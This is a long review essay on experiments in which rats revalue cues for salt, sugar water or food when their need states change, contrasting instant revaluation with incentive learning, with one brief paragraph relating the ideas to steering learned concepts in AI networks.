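# Redirecting learned wants without retraining: what the learned model must already represent

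## What it means to redirect a learned want without retraining

Redirecting a learned want means changing what an animal or an AI system pursues without changing what it has learned about the world. The standard example is a rat experiment in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013). The experimenters slid a metal lever into the cage shortly before squirting intensely salty water into each rat's mouth, and the rats learned to keep away from the lever. The experimenters then gave the rats injections that mimic a severe sodium shortage, a condition the rats had never been in. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, although they had not tasted the salty water since the injections.

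The rats seem to have learned beforehand that the lever predicted something salty, and their brains could apparently work out afresh what saltiness was worth. A memory of past pleasure cannot explain why they approached the lever, because every salty squirt that followed it had been unpleasant. A memory that the lever was bad would have kept them away.

The lever in this experiment is a *cue*, a learned signal that predicts an *outcome*, here salty water in the mouth. A *want* is the motivation that a cue or a plan evokes, which experimenters measure by approach or effort. It is distinct from the pleasure of the outcome. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats wanting, liking and learning as separable parts of reward. The distinction matters for the salt result because the rats wanted the lever before they had ever liked the taste that followed it.

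A *need state* is a bodily condition that changes what is worth having. Food is more rewarding to a hungry person and warmth to a cold one, and even nasty seawater tastes rewarding to someone short of sodium, as Berridge (2018) notes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. He credits the psychologist Frederick Toates with proposing in the 1980s that need states also make the cues for these things more rewarding.

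The *innate evaluator* is hardwired circuitry that assigns value to certain signals according to the need state. For sodium, evidence of this circuitry goes back to Curt Richter, who removed rats' adrenal glands and found that their survival then depended on eating more salt. Krause and Sakai (2007), in *Richter and Sodium Appetite*, describe sodium appetite as an innate behavioural mechanism for balancing the body's salt and water.

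The *learned model* is what the animal or AI system has learned about which events predict which others. It can be very simple. *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (Dayan and Berridge, 2014), a theoretical follow-up to the rat experiment, describes a version in which the cue comes to evoke some of the outcome's sensory qualities, without any planning.

Finally, a *feature* is a property of an outcome, such as saltiness, that a learned model may or may not encode. Any outcome has many features, and it is not obvious which ones an animal remembers. According to Yameng Zhang's *Neural Circuits Underlying Salt-Taste Valence* (2026), weak salt solutions act on taste receptors specific to sodium, while strong ones activate the pathways for bitter and sour. So a rat could in principle remember a very salty squirt as salty, as bitter, or simply as horrible.

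### Cached values and predicted features

The simplest thing a rat could store about the lever is a *cached value*, a number representing how good or bad the lever has been, with no record of why. Many theories of reward learning use such numbers, which the animal raises or lowers after each trial by comparing what it got with what it expected. By the end of training, the salt lever's number is strongly negative. If the rat then runs short of sodium, the number doesn't change until the rat tastes the salty water again and finds it pleasant, so a rat that relied only on cached values would keep avoiding the lever.

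A rat might instead store a prediction of features, such as that a lever signals a salty taste. This prediction has no value until the evaluator combines it with the rat's current need state, so the same prediction can repel the rat at one time and attract it when its needs change. Robinson and Berridge interpret their result this way. They argue that the rats drew on a sensory memory of saltiness, which is separate from any memory of how pleasant or unpleasant the salt had been.

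One could try to keep the cached value and let the need state act on it directly. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) proposes roughly this, with a factor for the body's current condition that adjusts the cue's stored value when the animal meets the cue. But the adjustment has to be selective. Suppose the cage had another lever that came before a mild electric shock, and its stored value happened to equal the salt lever's. A shortage of sodium ought to raise the value of the salt lever and leave the shock lever alone, but any rule that uses only the stored values must treat both levers alike. To apply the right factor to the right cue, the brain needs to know which kind of outcome is coming, and a cached value doesn't contain that information. Dayan and Berridge make this point themselves, though Berridge was an author of the earlier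 model.

The rats did not change their behaviour toward a lever that predicted sugar water or one that predicted nothing, but neither lever was a cue for something unpleasant. The experiment alone therefore does not rule out the possibility that low sodium makes every cue for something unpleasant attractive. This is implausible, since it would also lead a sodium-starved rat to approach the smell of a cat.

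An animal can revalue one kind of reward without a detailed model of the world. In *Reward Bases* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2024), a simulated animal keeps a separate running value for each kind of reward, such as food or water, and weights each value by its current needs before adding them up. These are still cached values, adjusted trial by trial in the usual way. The model nevertheless reproduces the instant change of behaviour seen in the salt experiment, because it learned the values separately. If it had stored only the total, it could not have recovered the separate values later.

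### Encoded, linked and readable

A change in the evaluator can redirect a want toward a feature only if the learned model distinguishes that feature from others (*encoded*), the cue activates it (*linked*), and the evaluator receives it (*readable*). Any one of these conditions can fail while the other two hold.

Dayan and Berridge use an everyday example to show what happens without encoding. Someone walking down a street near mealtime smells cooking but cannot tell what the dish is. The smell may still make the walker hungry, because it registers as some sort of tasty food. If the dish is fried fish, and the walker has just eaten a large plate of fried fish and wants no more, the smell still attracts, because the walker does not recognize it as fish. They call such a blurred representation "defocused" and suggest that long training can produce it, as the details of a particular food merge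 into a general category.

A habit can lose its link to the outcome that first motivated it. Steven Byrnes's essay *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) gives the example of a man who walks to a shelf to get candy. At first, the thought of candy makes the walk appealing. After enough repetitions, the walk becomes appealing in itself, and he may reach the shelf without having thought of candy. If he has since stopped liking sweets, his brain still has a representation of candy and would respond to it, but nothing about the walk activates that representation.

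Animal experiments offer a parallel. When an outcome changes in value, animals quickly change their response to a cue that directly preceded it, but they change less in their response to a cue they learned about only through another cue. The usual explanation, Dayan and Berridge report, is that the more remote cue triggers the response directly, without bringing the outcome to mind.

Byrnes retells a story from the psychologist Anthony Dickinson as an example of a feature that is encoded and linked but not readable. On holiday in Sicily, Dickinson ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and vomited that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see the melons, and he gagged when he put a piece in his mouth. The sickness had given him an aversion to watermelon, but for most of the walk the aversion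 had no effect on what he wanted.

Byrnes explains this by the limited information that reaches the brain's evaluator. In his theory, the hypothalamus and brainstem contain the hardwired rules about what is good in each need state, but they receive only some of the brain's predictions. They get one broad prediction of how well things are going and hundreds of narrow predictions about particular bodily events, such as nausea or a salty taste. The narrow predictions fade quickly when the outcome is some way off or the animal is distracted. The idea of watermelon therefore kept its old general appeal from a distance, and the prediction of nausea reached the evaluator only near the stalls. In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified. He points out that after the gagging, even the thought of eating watermelon would have turned Dickinson's stomach, so at least some bodily predictions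 in humans must extend further than the story suggests.

Dayan and Berridge also use watermelon as an example, but they suggest the problem may lie in the encoding. The idea that sets a person walking could be a vague one of juicy, pleasant food, without the specific taste that now causes sickness. This would also fit Dickinson's story, and someone who watched him walk to the market could not tell which account was right. Behaviour can show that a want failed to change, but it often doesn't show which requirement was missing, which is one reason to look at brain recordings and artificial systems as well as at what animals do.

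### When the feature covers the wrong cases

A feature can meet all three requirements and still direct the want at the wrong thing. Someone who has learned that sweet drinks are filling may reach for a diet lemonade when hungry. The person represents sweetness well, the bottle calls it up, and hunger makes it attractive, but the drink contains almost no energy. Sweetness here is a *proxy*, a feature that usually accompanies the one that matters and that a person or animal can pursue in its place.

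The boundary can also be too narrow. Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and then tested them thirsty. The rats favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Psychologists call this *incentive learning*, in which an animal learns an outcome's value in a need state by consuming it in that state. Byrnes recounts that with a weaker sugar solution, the rats adjusted at once. Dickinson and Balleine suspected that the weak solution tasted like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. If they were right, what the rats had learned about water extended to weak sugar water but not to strong sugar water, although both relieve thirst.

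In this case the broad category helped the rats. Whether a learned feature is too broad or too narrow depends on what the evaluator needs it for, and the feature was learned before that need arose.

### What counts as "without retraining"

*Revaluation* is a change in the value of a cue or action without new experience of its outcome in the new state. It counts as happening without retraining only if the evaluator or its weights change and the learned model does not. In *Reward Bases*, for example, when the simulated animal becomes thirsty, water counts for more in the total, but everything the animal learned about where to find water stays the same. Changing the weights can produce any mixture of the kinds of reward that the animal tracked separately during learning, but nothing else. If the animal had tracked all fluids together, changing the weights could make it want fluids more, but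 could not make it want salty ones in particular.

Incentive learning counts as retraining. A rat that tastes salt water while short of sodium, enjoys it and then approaches the lever has learned something new about the outcome. Robinson and Berridge ruled this out by first showing the sodium-deprived rats the lever without any salt water. They chose sodium because laboratory rats do not normally run short of it, so the rats were unlikely to have learned already what salt is worth in that state. Most animals, by contrast, have at some time eaten until they were nearly full, and may already have learned what food is worth then.

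A harder case is when the need state is one of the inputs to a learned value. A rat that has often drunk while thirsty may have learned that drinking when thirsty is good. The next time it becomes thirsty, its behaviour changes at once, without new learning. This immediate change does not prove that an innate evaluator has used a predicted feature, because earlier experience in the same state could also explain it.

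Byrnes concedes that this could be true even of the salt experiment. The rats might occasionally have been slightly short of sodium while eating faintly salty feed, and might have generalized from that to very salty water. He thinks this is less likely than his own explanation, in which the prediction of salt stays the same but the evaluator responds to it differently. He still thinks it is worth checking, and if it were correct, the experiment would be weaker evidence for an innate evaluator.

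The same question arises for AI systems, because a trained neural network already represents many concepts and its developers may try to change its goals by acting on those representations. They can add a *steering vector*, a direction in the network's internal activations that pushes its output toward a concept. Byrnes suggested another method in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats* (2020), which he has since replaced with his 2024 essay. In this method, a separate module learns to detect when a concept is active in the system and rewards the system accordingly. If the network does not represent the intended concept, or represents one that covers the wrong cases, both methods may push the system toward something else.

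## Behavioural experiments in which a salt cue is revalued at once

### The lever experiment

Robinson and Berridge ran their behavioural test on twelve female rats. They squirted salt water and sugar water into each rat's mouth through an implanted tube, because rats will not usually drink water as salty as the experiment needed. The salt water was 9% sodium chloride, about three times as salty as the sea. One lever always came out shortly before a squirt of salt water. A second lever, on the opposite wall, came out before a squirt of sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The salt and sugar levers each had their own sound, such as a tone or white noise, which made them easier to tell apart.

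Training included at least 50 pairings of levers and fluids. The rats sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall when the salt lever appeared, but they approached the sugar lever and nibbled it.

The experimenters then injected all twelve rats with furosemide, which makes the body lose sodium in the urine, and deoxycorticosterone, which acts like a hormone that the body releases when sodium runs low. By the next day the rats had a strong appetite for salt. The experimenters showed them the levers again, at first with no fluid.

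The rats' behaviour changed within a few seconds of the salt lever's first appearance. They grasped the lever and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Once it had appeared, every rat stayed within 8 centimetres of it. One rat had gone to the lever's spot on the wall before it came out, presumably because the place had also become a sign that salt was coming.

After the injections, the lever also made more than 80% of the rats move as they do when they taste something pleasant, for example by sticking out their tongues. So the cue seems to have evoked some of the pleasure of salt, as well as the wanting, before any salt arrived.

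In the second half of the session, the salty water followed the lever again. The rats showed these signs of pleasure at the taste about forty times as often as on any earlier day, but they approached the lever no more keenly than they had about an hour earlier, when nothing followed it. If they had needed to taste the salt to learn that it was now good, their interest in the lever should have grown.

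### What the comparisons rule out

The rats' response to the sugar lever did not change, which counts against the possibility that a shortage of sodium makes rats keener on every reward. However, they had approached that lever eagerly all along and may have had little room to increase. Their unchanged response to the third lever is more informative. They had almost never approached it, so general restlessness or a new urge to chew on metal would have shown up there.

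Robinson and Berridge point out that the sugar lever may also have helped because the rats, by learning to approach and nibble it, may have come to treat metal levers as potentially attractive. Most of the rats had also met a fourth lever, which came before a sugar pellet, in an earlier screening test. Without this experience, a rat might have shown its interest in salt differently. But the experience cannot explain why the rats approached the salt lever and not the one that predicted nothing.

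Every rat received the injections, so the main comparison is between each rat's behaviour before and after them. After the test, the experimenters gave the rats five days of free access to salt and then showed them the levers again, without fluid. The rats partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, which is evidence that neither the drugs nor the passage of time had permanently changed how they responded to it. They had last tasted the 9% solution on the day of the test, when they enjoyed it, so a memory of its most recent value would have kept them approaching the lever. The return to avoidance was incomplete, perhaps because that experience had left some trace.

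Twelve rats is a small sample, but the change was large and appeared in essentially all of them. For behaviour on the salt lever's first appearance, the p-value was 0.001. If the injections had no effect, a difference this large would arise in about one in a thousand such experiments. The evidence for immediate approach alone is weaker, with a p-value of 0.038.

### Learning about sodium before needing it

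Psychologists had known since the 1960s that rats can learn how to get sodium before they are short of it. *George Wolf and Innate Mechanisms of Sodium Appetite* (Spector, 2015) describes how Krieckhaus and Wolf (1968) trained six groups of thirsty rats to press a lever for a drink. Three groups received solutions of different sodium salts, and the other three received potassium chloride, calcium chloride or plain water. The experimenters then depleted all the rats of sodium, let them drink as much water as they liked, and returned them to levers that no longer delivered anything. The rats that had earned sodium pressed two to three times as much as the others, whichever sodium salt they had received.

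This is hard to explain if the rats had stored only how rewarding the lever was, because during training they valued the drinks for relieving thirst and sodium had no special importance. Krieckhaus and Wolf also trained two more groups, one with sodium chloride and one with water, and tested them without depleting them. These rats pressed no more than the depleted rats that had never earned sodium. This counts against the possibility that the sodium solutions were slightly better drinks and so might have left a stronger habit of pressing. Pressing increased only when a rat had learned about sodium and then came to need it. The rats must have stored the taste of sodium, or something equally specific, when it made no difference to what they did.

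Psychologists call this latent learning. Stouffer (2006), in *The Neurobiology of Latent Learning in the Rat using Salt Appetite*, gives an everyday example. Someone walking down a street notices a Peruvian restaurant but does not stop or try to remember it. Weeks later, a friend suggests Peruvian food, and the walker recalls where the restaurant is.

The lever experiment had only one unpleasant outcome. The groups that pressed for potassium or calcium also help fill that gap, by showing that a shortage of sodium does not make rats work for just any mineral solution. Whatever the rats stored covered three different sodium salts but excluded potassium and calcium. It is not perfectly accurate, since rats treat the taste of lithium almost exactly like that of sodium chloride.

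Khavari and Eisman repeated the experiment in 1971 and added a sugar solution. According to Stouffer, rats that lacked nothing did not keep pressing longer for sugar than for water or salt, even though sugar is rewarding in itself. They kept pressing longer only when they lacked what they had pressed for. Coldwell and Tordoff later showed that the same method works with calcium in place of sodium, so the effect is not specific to salt.

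These experiments do not show what the rats had linked to sodium. Each rat in the 1968 experiment earned only one kind of drink, so it could have associated sodium with the lever or with the cage as a whole. Later work by Anthony Dickinson suggests it was the cage. Robinson and Berridge argue that the older studies also did not establish whether the cues had become attractive in themselves or only signalled a possible way to relieve an unpleasant state. Either way, the rats had to remember that sodium was available there.

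### Flavours and places as cues

A flavour can also serve as the cue. In an experiment by Fudim (1978), rats received salt together with an almond or banana flavour. Fudim then injected them with formalin, which draws fluid out of the bloodstream, to make them need sodium. When given the flavoured solution again, the rats drank more of it than before. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes that in this and similar experiments the test drink contained no salt, and the rats had not tasted salt since the shortage began.

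Coldwell and Tordoff (1993) gave rats one flavour with salted food and another with unsalted food. Stouffer reports that the rats ate significantly more of the unsalted food while they had enough sodium, but preferred the flavour paired with the salted food once they were depleted. As with the salt lever, remembering which food had been better would have led them to the wrong choice. Westbrook and colleagues (1995) found a similar preference for an almond flavour that rats had earlier tasted with salt.

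Berridge and Schulkin (1989) paired flavours that are unpleasant on their own, bitter quinine and sour citric acid, with salt while rats had plenty of sodium. When the rats later ran short of sodium, they came to prefer these flavours. Berridge and Schulkin also reported a shift in palatability, meaning how pleasant the taste itself is to the rat. Researchers usually judge this from the rat's mouth and face. A rat sticks out its tongue and licks when it likes a taste, and gapes when it does not. Berridge and colleagues had found in 1984 that rats with enough sodium react to salt with a mixture of the two, but react only positively the first time they are depleted. The 1989 experiment extended this change to tastes that had only accompanied salt.

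A flavour cue demands less of a rat than a lever does. Salt and almond reach the tongue together, so the rat does not have to predict the salt, and it may remember the two as a single taste. The flavour experiments therefore give good evidence that rats store saltiness along with whatever accompanies it, but weaker evidence that a separate signal can make them recall saltiness before they taste it.

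In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, Stouffer and White (2005) let rats drink a salt solution in one compartment of a box and water in the other, on alternate days. They later let the rats move freely between the compartments, with no drinks in either. Rats short of sodium spent more time on the salt side, and rats with enough sodium spent more time on the water side.

In the experiments in Stouffer's thesis, the rats were thirsty during training, and the salt solution was mild enough that they drank about as much of it as of water. High walls hid most of the room, and the experimenter turned the box around between training trials, so the rats had to rely on the look, feel and smell of each compartment. The first experiment used four groups of twelve rats. Two groups drank water on both sides and later showed no preference, whether or not they were short of sodium.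 A need for sodium therefore does not by itself draw rats to a particular compartment.

In that experiment, Stouffer depleted the rats by feeding them a very low-salt diet for two weeks. In the second, with 30 rats, he injected furosemide instead. Both methods gave the same result, so the preference is unlikely to be a side effect of the drug. This is also some reassurance about the lever experiment, which relied on injections alone. In both of Stouffer's experiments, the amount of extra salt solution the rats drank after the test accounted for roughly half of the variation in the strength of their preference for the salt side.

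Stouffer then gave the rats in the second experiment one more round of training and switched their states. Rats that had been short of sodium now had enough, and the others were depleted for the first time. The preferences also switched, but only for the first ten minutes of the test. They then disappeared, possibly because the rats had by then spent half an hour in the compartments without finding a drink. The newly depleted rats are the important ones because they had tasted salt only while they had enough sodium and had first preferred the water side, yet they now went to the salt side.

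Another of Stouffer's experiments suggests that rats need some repetition to link a place with salt. Twelve thirsty rats had only two rounds of training, compared with four for the earlier groups, and showed no preference for either side when he later depleted them of sodium. They could presumably taste the salt as well as the other rats, but they probably hadn't associated the taste strongly enough with the compartment. In other circumstances rats learn faster. Hartzell and colleagues (1985) studied rats with damage to part of the brain's taste pathway, which normally abolishes the increased appetite for salt that depletion causes. The rats still drank more salt when depleted if they had tasted it before the damage, even for just 30 seconds, but only when the salt was in the same location as before.

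As of 2026, no other laboratory appears to have published a repeat of the full lever experiment. Later research has mostly taken the effect as a starting point. Neuronline's *Adaptive Behavior Without New Learning*, an account of work on a brain region called the ventral pallidum, describes rats seeking salt, and responding to cues for it, before they have tasted it while salt-depleted. Studies over several decades have supported the general finding with levers, flavours and places. The evidence for the stronger claim, that a lever which rats strongly avoid can become attractive at once, comes mainly from Robinson and Berridge's twelve rats, because most of the other studies used salt solutions that were mild or only slightly disliked.

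### Whether earlier experience could explain the result

The main rival explanation, which Byrnes concedes, is that the rats had already learned what salt is worth from mild shortages and faintly salty feed. In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* he also warns against confident claims about what a rat could not have worked out from its past. With the weak sugar water, for example, researchers considered what the rats already knew about water only after an attempt to replicate the original result failed.

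Spector similarly notes that laboratory chow contains salt, so one cannot completely rule out that rats know the taste of sodium chloride before an experiment begins. But he thinks it is safe to assume that they have never tasted a pure salt solution, or tasted salt while recovering from a sodium deficiency.

An experiment by Handal (1965), also described by Spector, makes the rival explanation less plausible. Sodium-depleted rats were given a salt solution for the first time. Within seconds of tasting it, they licked vigorously at sodium chloride, even at a concentration that rats normally avoid, and at sodium bicarbonate. They hardly licked potassium chloride or calcium chloride. The response came too quickly for the rats to have noticed any benefit to their bodies. For the rival explanation to hold, the rats must have learned from earlier experience that sodium, and not just any mineral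 taste, is good in a shortage. They would have had difficulty learning this from chow, because it mixes a little sodium with many other tastes, and rats eat it whether or not they need sodium.

It also matters how often laboratory rats run short of sodium. Stouffer reports a study by Curtis and colleagues (2001) in which rats on a low-salt diet began to lick a salt solution faster after two days, but drank significantly more of it over 24 hours only after a week. Rats with constant access to ordinary chow should rarely go two days without sodium, so they would have had few chances to learn. But the study also shows that a mild shortage can change how a rat responds to salt before it changes how much the rat drinks, so an experimenter who checked only daily intake could miss such episodes.

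*Salt appetite consequent on sodium depletion in the suckling rat pup* reports that sodium depletion makes pups keener on a 3% salt solution even before weaning age, though their ability to choose between salt and water continues to develop between 17 and 24 days of age. Because young pups have had less time to learn, this early appetite fits an innate response to the taste of sodium better than a response learned from months of eating chow. However, the pups could taste the solution during the test, so rats might still need experience before a cue that only predicts salt could motivate them. A closer test would teach pups a cue for salt, then present the cue alone after depleting them of sodium for the first time.

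Experience affects how strong a rat's salt appetite is. *Salt Appetite Is Reduced by a Single Experience of Drinking Hypertonic Saline* found that one day of drinking very salty water had long-lasting effects on rats' appetite for salt. The same paper notes that repeated sodium depletion makes rats drink more salty water later. Clark and Bernstein (2006) found that rats with a history of depletion worked harder for salt, although they did not seem to find it more pleasant. An ordinary laboratory upbringing may therefore also affect how a rat responds to its first severe sodium shortage. But an experience can strengthen or weaken an appetite without having created it.

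The dispute matters less for what the rats had to remember about the lever. Even if early life had taught them that salty food is good when they are short of sodium, it could not have taught them anything about a lever they first met in the experiment, where it had only come before something disgusting. For the earlier learning to apply, the lever would still have to bring saltiness to mind. In Byrnes's alternative, the value of salt is learned instead of coming from an innate evaluator, but both explanations require the rats to have encoded saltiness and linked it to the lever.

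An experiment could separate the two explanations by controlling rats' sodium supply from before birth. Experimenters would keep one set of pups and their mothers well supplied, and give the pups as much of their sodium as possible by a route that bypasses the mouth. A second set of pups would eat slightly salty food during several mild shortages. Both sets would then learn that a lever predicts very salty water, and would see the lever again, without the water, during their first severe shortage. If the response depends on earlier learning, only the second set should approach the lever. If both sets approach it equally, an innate evaluator would be a much better explanation.

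## Behavioural experiments in which a known outcome is not revalued

Rats can adjust at once to a shortage of sodium when they expect salt, but they often fail to adjust to thirst when they expect sugar water. Anthony Dickinson, Bernard Balleine and their colleagues studied such failures for decades. Their rats had learned what an action would bring, but when their needs changed, they often went on acting as if the outcome still had its old value. They valued it appropriately as soon as they tasted it in the new need state.

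### Tasting the outcome in the new state

Dickinson and Dawson (1988, 1989) introduced the experiment with sugar water and thirst, which Dickinson and Balleine later reviewed and built on. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for sugar water and the other for food pellets. The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected the lever and chain, so neither produced anything during the test.

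In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992), rats worked harder at the action that had brought sugar water only if they had previously consumed both sugar water and pellets while thirsty. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson explain that the rats should do so even without that experience if they know which action brings which outcome and their current need state determines what each outcome is worth.

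In the version Byrnes describes in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, the tasting came first, in sessions with no lever or chain. Some rats tasted the sugar water and pellets while thirsty and others while hungry. Only the rats that had tasted them while thirsty later favoured the action that produced sugar water. The rats had not yet used a lever, so they could not have learned anything about it from the tasting. They learned how good sugar water is when they are thirsty, and later applied this to an action that led to sugar water.

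Balleine (1992) found the same pattern with different levels of hunger. Rats that had learned to press for pellets while hungry kept pressing at the same rate after eating their fill, unless they had earlier eaten the pellets while full. Rats that had learned while full did not press detectably more when hungry, unless they had earlier eaten the pellets while hungry. These results contradict an older theory that a need simply energizes behaviour, which predicts that hungrier rats should always press more for food.

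Lopez and colleagues tested thirst in the same way. They gave 32 rats either a lemon-flavoured starch solution or sugar water made slightly bitter with quinine. Half the rats first drank their solution while thirsty, and the other half drank it when they had plenty of water. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for it. Before the test, half of each group drank as much water as they liked.

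Among the rats that were no longer thirsty, those that had previously drunk the solution when not thirsty pressed 40% as often as in their last training session. Those that had drunk it only while thirsty pressed 107% as often. Rats that were still thirsty pressed 53% or 66% as often, depending on their earlier experience. Each group had only eight rats, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop in the first group was statistically reliable.

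The rats that failed to adjust had drunk the solution as many times as those that adjusted, so familiarity with it was not enough. Rats adjusted only if they had drunk it in the state in which the experimenters later tested them.

Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, made the opposite change, with seven rats per group. While the lever delivered nothing, thirst increased pressing only in rats that had previously drunk the solution while thirsty. When the lever began to deliver the drink again, both groups of thirsty rats pressed at similarly high rates. The rats without the earlier experience evidently found the drink just as rewarding once they had it. Their evaluator worked normally on a drink they were tasting, but had little effect on how much they pressed for one they only expected.

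In one exception, rats that had learned while thirsty and were tested while hungry favoured an action that had earned sugar water over one that had earned salt water, without tasting either drink again. The experimenters attributed this to hunger and thirst affecting each other unevenly. Rats short of water also eat less, for example, so the thirsty rats may already have learned something about sugar while partly hungry.

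### What the rats knew about the lever

Lopez and colleagues addressed the possibility that the rats failed to adjust because the lever did not remind them of any particular drink. They taught 36 rats two actions, one for a starch solution and one for a sugar solution. Each rat had previously drunk one of these solutions while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When later tested while not thirsty, the rats cut back more on the action that had earned the drink they had previously had in that state than on the other action.

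The rats had received both drinks in the same cage, so a general association between the cage and drinking could not have produced this difference. They must have connected each action with its own drink. In the terms used earlier, the drinks were encoded and linked to the actions.

The rats that failed to adjust in the simpler experiment had similar training with a lever and had also drunk the solution beforehand, so pressing probably brought the drink to mind for them too. They lacked only the experience of drinking it in the test state. This is the main reason to think that a learned model can contain the right prediction without providing anything the evaluator can use.

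### The lever and the food flap

Balleine's rats also responded differently to a change in hunger at two steps of the same task. After pressing the lever, a rat had to walk to a recess in the wall and push open a flap to get its pellet. Rats that had learned while hungry, and had never eaten the pellets while full, pressed the lever frequently when full but did not open the flap. Rats that had learned while full pressed slowly when hungry but opened the flap often.

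The same rats, with the same need and the same experience of the pellets, therefore adjusted one action and not the other. This rules out many explanations of why they failed to adjust the lever press, such as that they had forgotten what the pellets were or were insensitive to being full.

Byrnes notes that the flap might have smelled of food, in which case the rats could have been responding to the pellets themselves. Later experiments make smell an unlikely explanation. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that removing the flap in a 1995 study made lever pressing respond directly to a change in need. The lever and the pellets were unchanged, but the press was now one step closer to the food.

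In another part of the 1995 study, again with no flap, rats earned a pellet by performing two actions in a fixed order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain. After filling up on their ordinary food, the rats performed the second action less but kept up the first. Tasting the pellets while full reduced the first action and had no further effect on the second.

Balleine and colleagues found the same difference when they made the outcome itself unpleasant. Sixteen thirsty rats performed a two-step sequence, first for plain water and then, in a single 30-minute session, for sugar water. Half the rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, immediately after this session. The other half received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sugar. The next day, the experimenters tested the rats without any drink. Both groups performed the first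 action about equally often, but the rats injected immediately performed the second action much less.

The rats knew that the actions formed a sequence. During training, they were most likely to perform the second action within two seconds of the first, whereas performing the second did not make the first more likely. So one action adjusted and the other did not, even though only a few seconds and one extra movement separated them. When the experimenters brought the sugar water back, the rats that now disliked it quickly reduced both actions.

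In the second experiment, all the rats received the injection straight after the sugar session. Some then tasted sugar water again before the test, while others tasted plain water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but not the second.

The distance between the lever press and the outcome may also explain a disagreement between laboratories. Balleine and Dickinson found that nausea after sugar water did not reduce lever pressing until the rats tasted the sugar again. Rescorla (1992, 1994) found a reduction without another tasting. Balleine and colleagues point out that Rescorla's rats did not have to open a flap, so their presses were closer to the reward.

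### Where the prediction of salt was attached

The older sodium experiments seem to conflict with these results. Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats had learned to press a lever for sodium, and they pressed more when they later needed it, without tasting it again. If rats must taste an outcome in the new state before they change how hard they work for it, these rats should not have pressed more.

Dickinson and Nicholas (1983) tested whether the lever had to produce the salt. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified description of their experiment, rats could get salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For some rats, pressing the lever opened the door to the salt water, while the door to the plain water occasionally opened by itself. For the others, the lever opened the door to the plain water, and the door to the salt water opened by itself. Both doors opened equally often overall. The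 experimenters then depleted the rats of sodium, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever.

Both groups pressed equally often, so it made no difference whether the lever had ever produced salt water. Lacking sodium made the rats press more, and the increase depended on how much salt water they had received during training. They therefore remembered the salt, and the memory affected their behaviour.

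The simplest explanation is that the rats associated salt with the cage. They had tasted it there, with no delay between entering the cage and the taste. The cage, or the sight of the door, could therefore bring salt to mind when they became short of sodium. Byrnes suggests that this made the rats generally keen to do something, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on.

In 1986, Dickinson re-examined the role of the lever's connection with salt, and he and Balleine later included the influence of the surroundings in a more general theory. In *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (1994), they propose that hunger, thirst and similar states affect purposeful actions through two processes. One depends on learned associations between the outcome and the place or signals that accompanied it, and the other is incentive learning.

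The two processes affect behaviour differently. In the sodium experiment, the rats adjusted immediately, but their increased effort went equally into a lever that had brought only plain water. In Lopez and colleagues' experiment with two drinks, the rats adjusted the right action, but only after earlier experience of each drink in the test state.

Some evidence also suggests that the processes differ in the brain. In *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) found that a dopamine-blocking drug stopped a cue from making rats work harder. Dayan and Berridge cite this study among others as evidence that incentive learning proceeds normally without dopamine signalling.

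The salt lever in Robinson and Berridge's experiment fits the first process. The rats did not have to do anything to get the salt, which arrived the instant the lever withdrew. Because the lever was both the cue for salt and the thing the rats approached, a poorly directed want could not show up as effort spent on the wrong action. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a cue can change value at once, but much weaker evidence that a rat can immediately work out which of several actions to take.

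### Byrnes's two routes to revaluation

Byrnes explains these differences by distinguishing two ways a change of need state can alter a want. The first works through a learned estimate of how good a thought or plan is, which can depend on bodily feelings. A rat that drinks sugar water while thirsty learns, in effect, that the combination of thirst and sugar water is good. Later, when it is thirsty and thinks of pressing a lever for sugar water, the estimate for that plan is high. The innate evaluator trained this estimate when the rat drank, but it need not assess the drink again when the rat is at the lever.

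In the second route, which Byrnes favours for the salt lever, the evaluator responds differently to the same prediction of a bodily event, such as a salty taste. This route needs no earlier experience of the outcome in that state.

A thirsty rat that has never drunk sugar water while thirsty cannot use the first route, because it has not learned the relevant combination. It also cannot use the second route if thinking of pressing the lever does not send the evaluator a prediction of relief from thirst. Its brain contains all the necessary information, but in separate places. The learned part predicts that pressing the lever leads to sugar water, and the evaluator contains the rule that drinking is good when thirsty.

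Byrnes suggests that the prediction does not occur because bodily predictions have a short range, the same limit he sees in Dickinson's walk to the watermelon stalls. On this view, a press that is several seconds and a short walk away from the drink is too remote, while opening the flap is close enough. The suggestion fits the established finding from simpler experiments that animals learn an association much more weakly if even a few seconds separate the cue from the outcome.

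Byrnes does not claim that distance explains everything. Predictions of salt, thirst relief and nausea may differ in how easily animals learn them and how far ahead they extend, so rats might have responded differently to salt than to sugar water even at the same distance. He thinks rats would still need incentive learning if the experimenters repeated the sugar-water procedure with salt, but he offers this only as his reading of the literature.

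The retraining in incentive learning can be brief and can happen outside the cage where the rat uses the lever. Lopez and colleagues' rats needed only three half-hour drinking sessions.

### Defocusing

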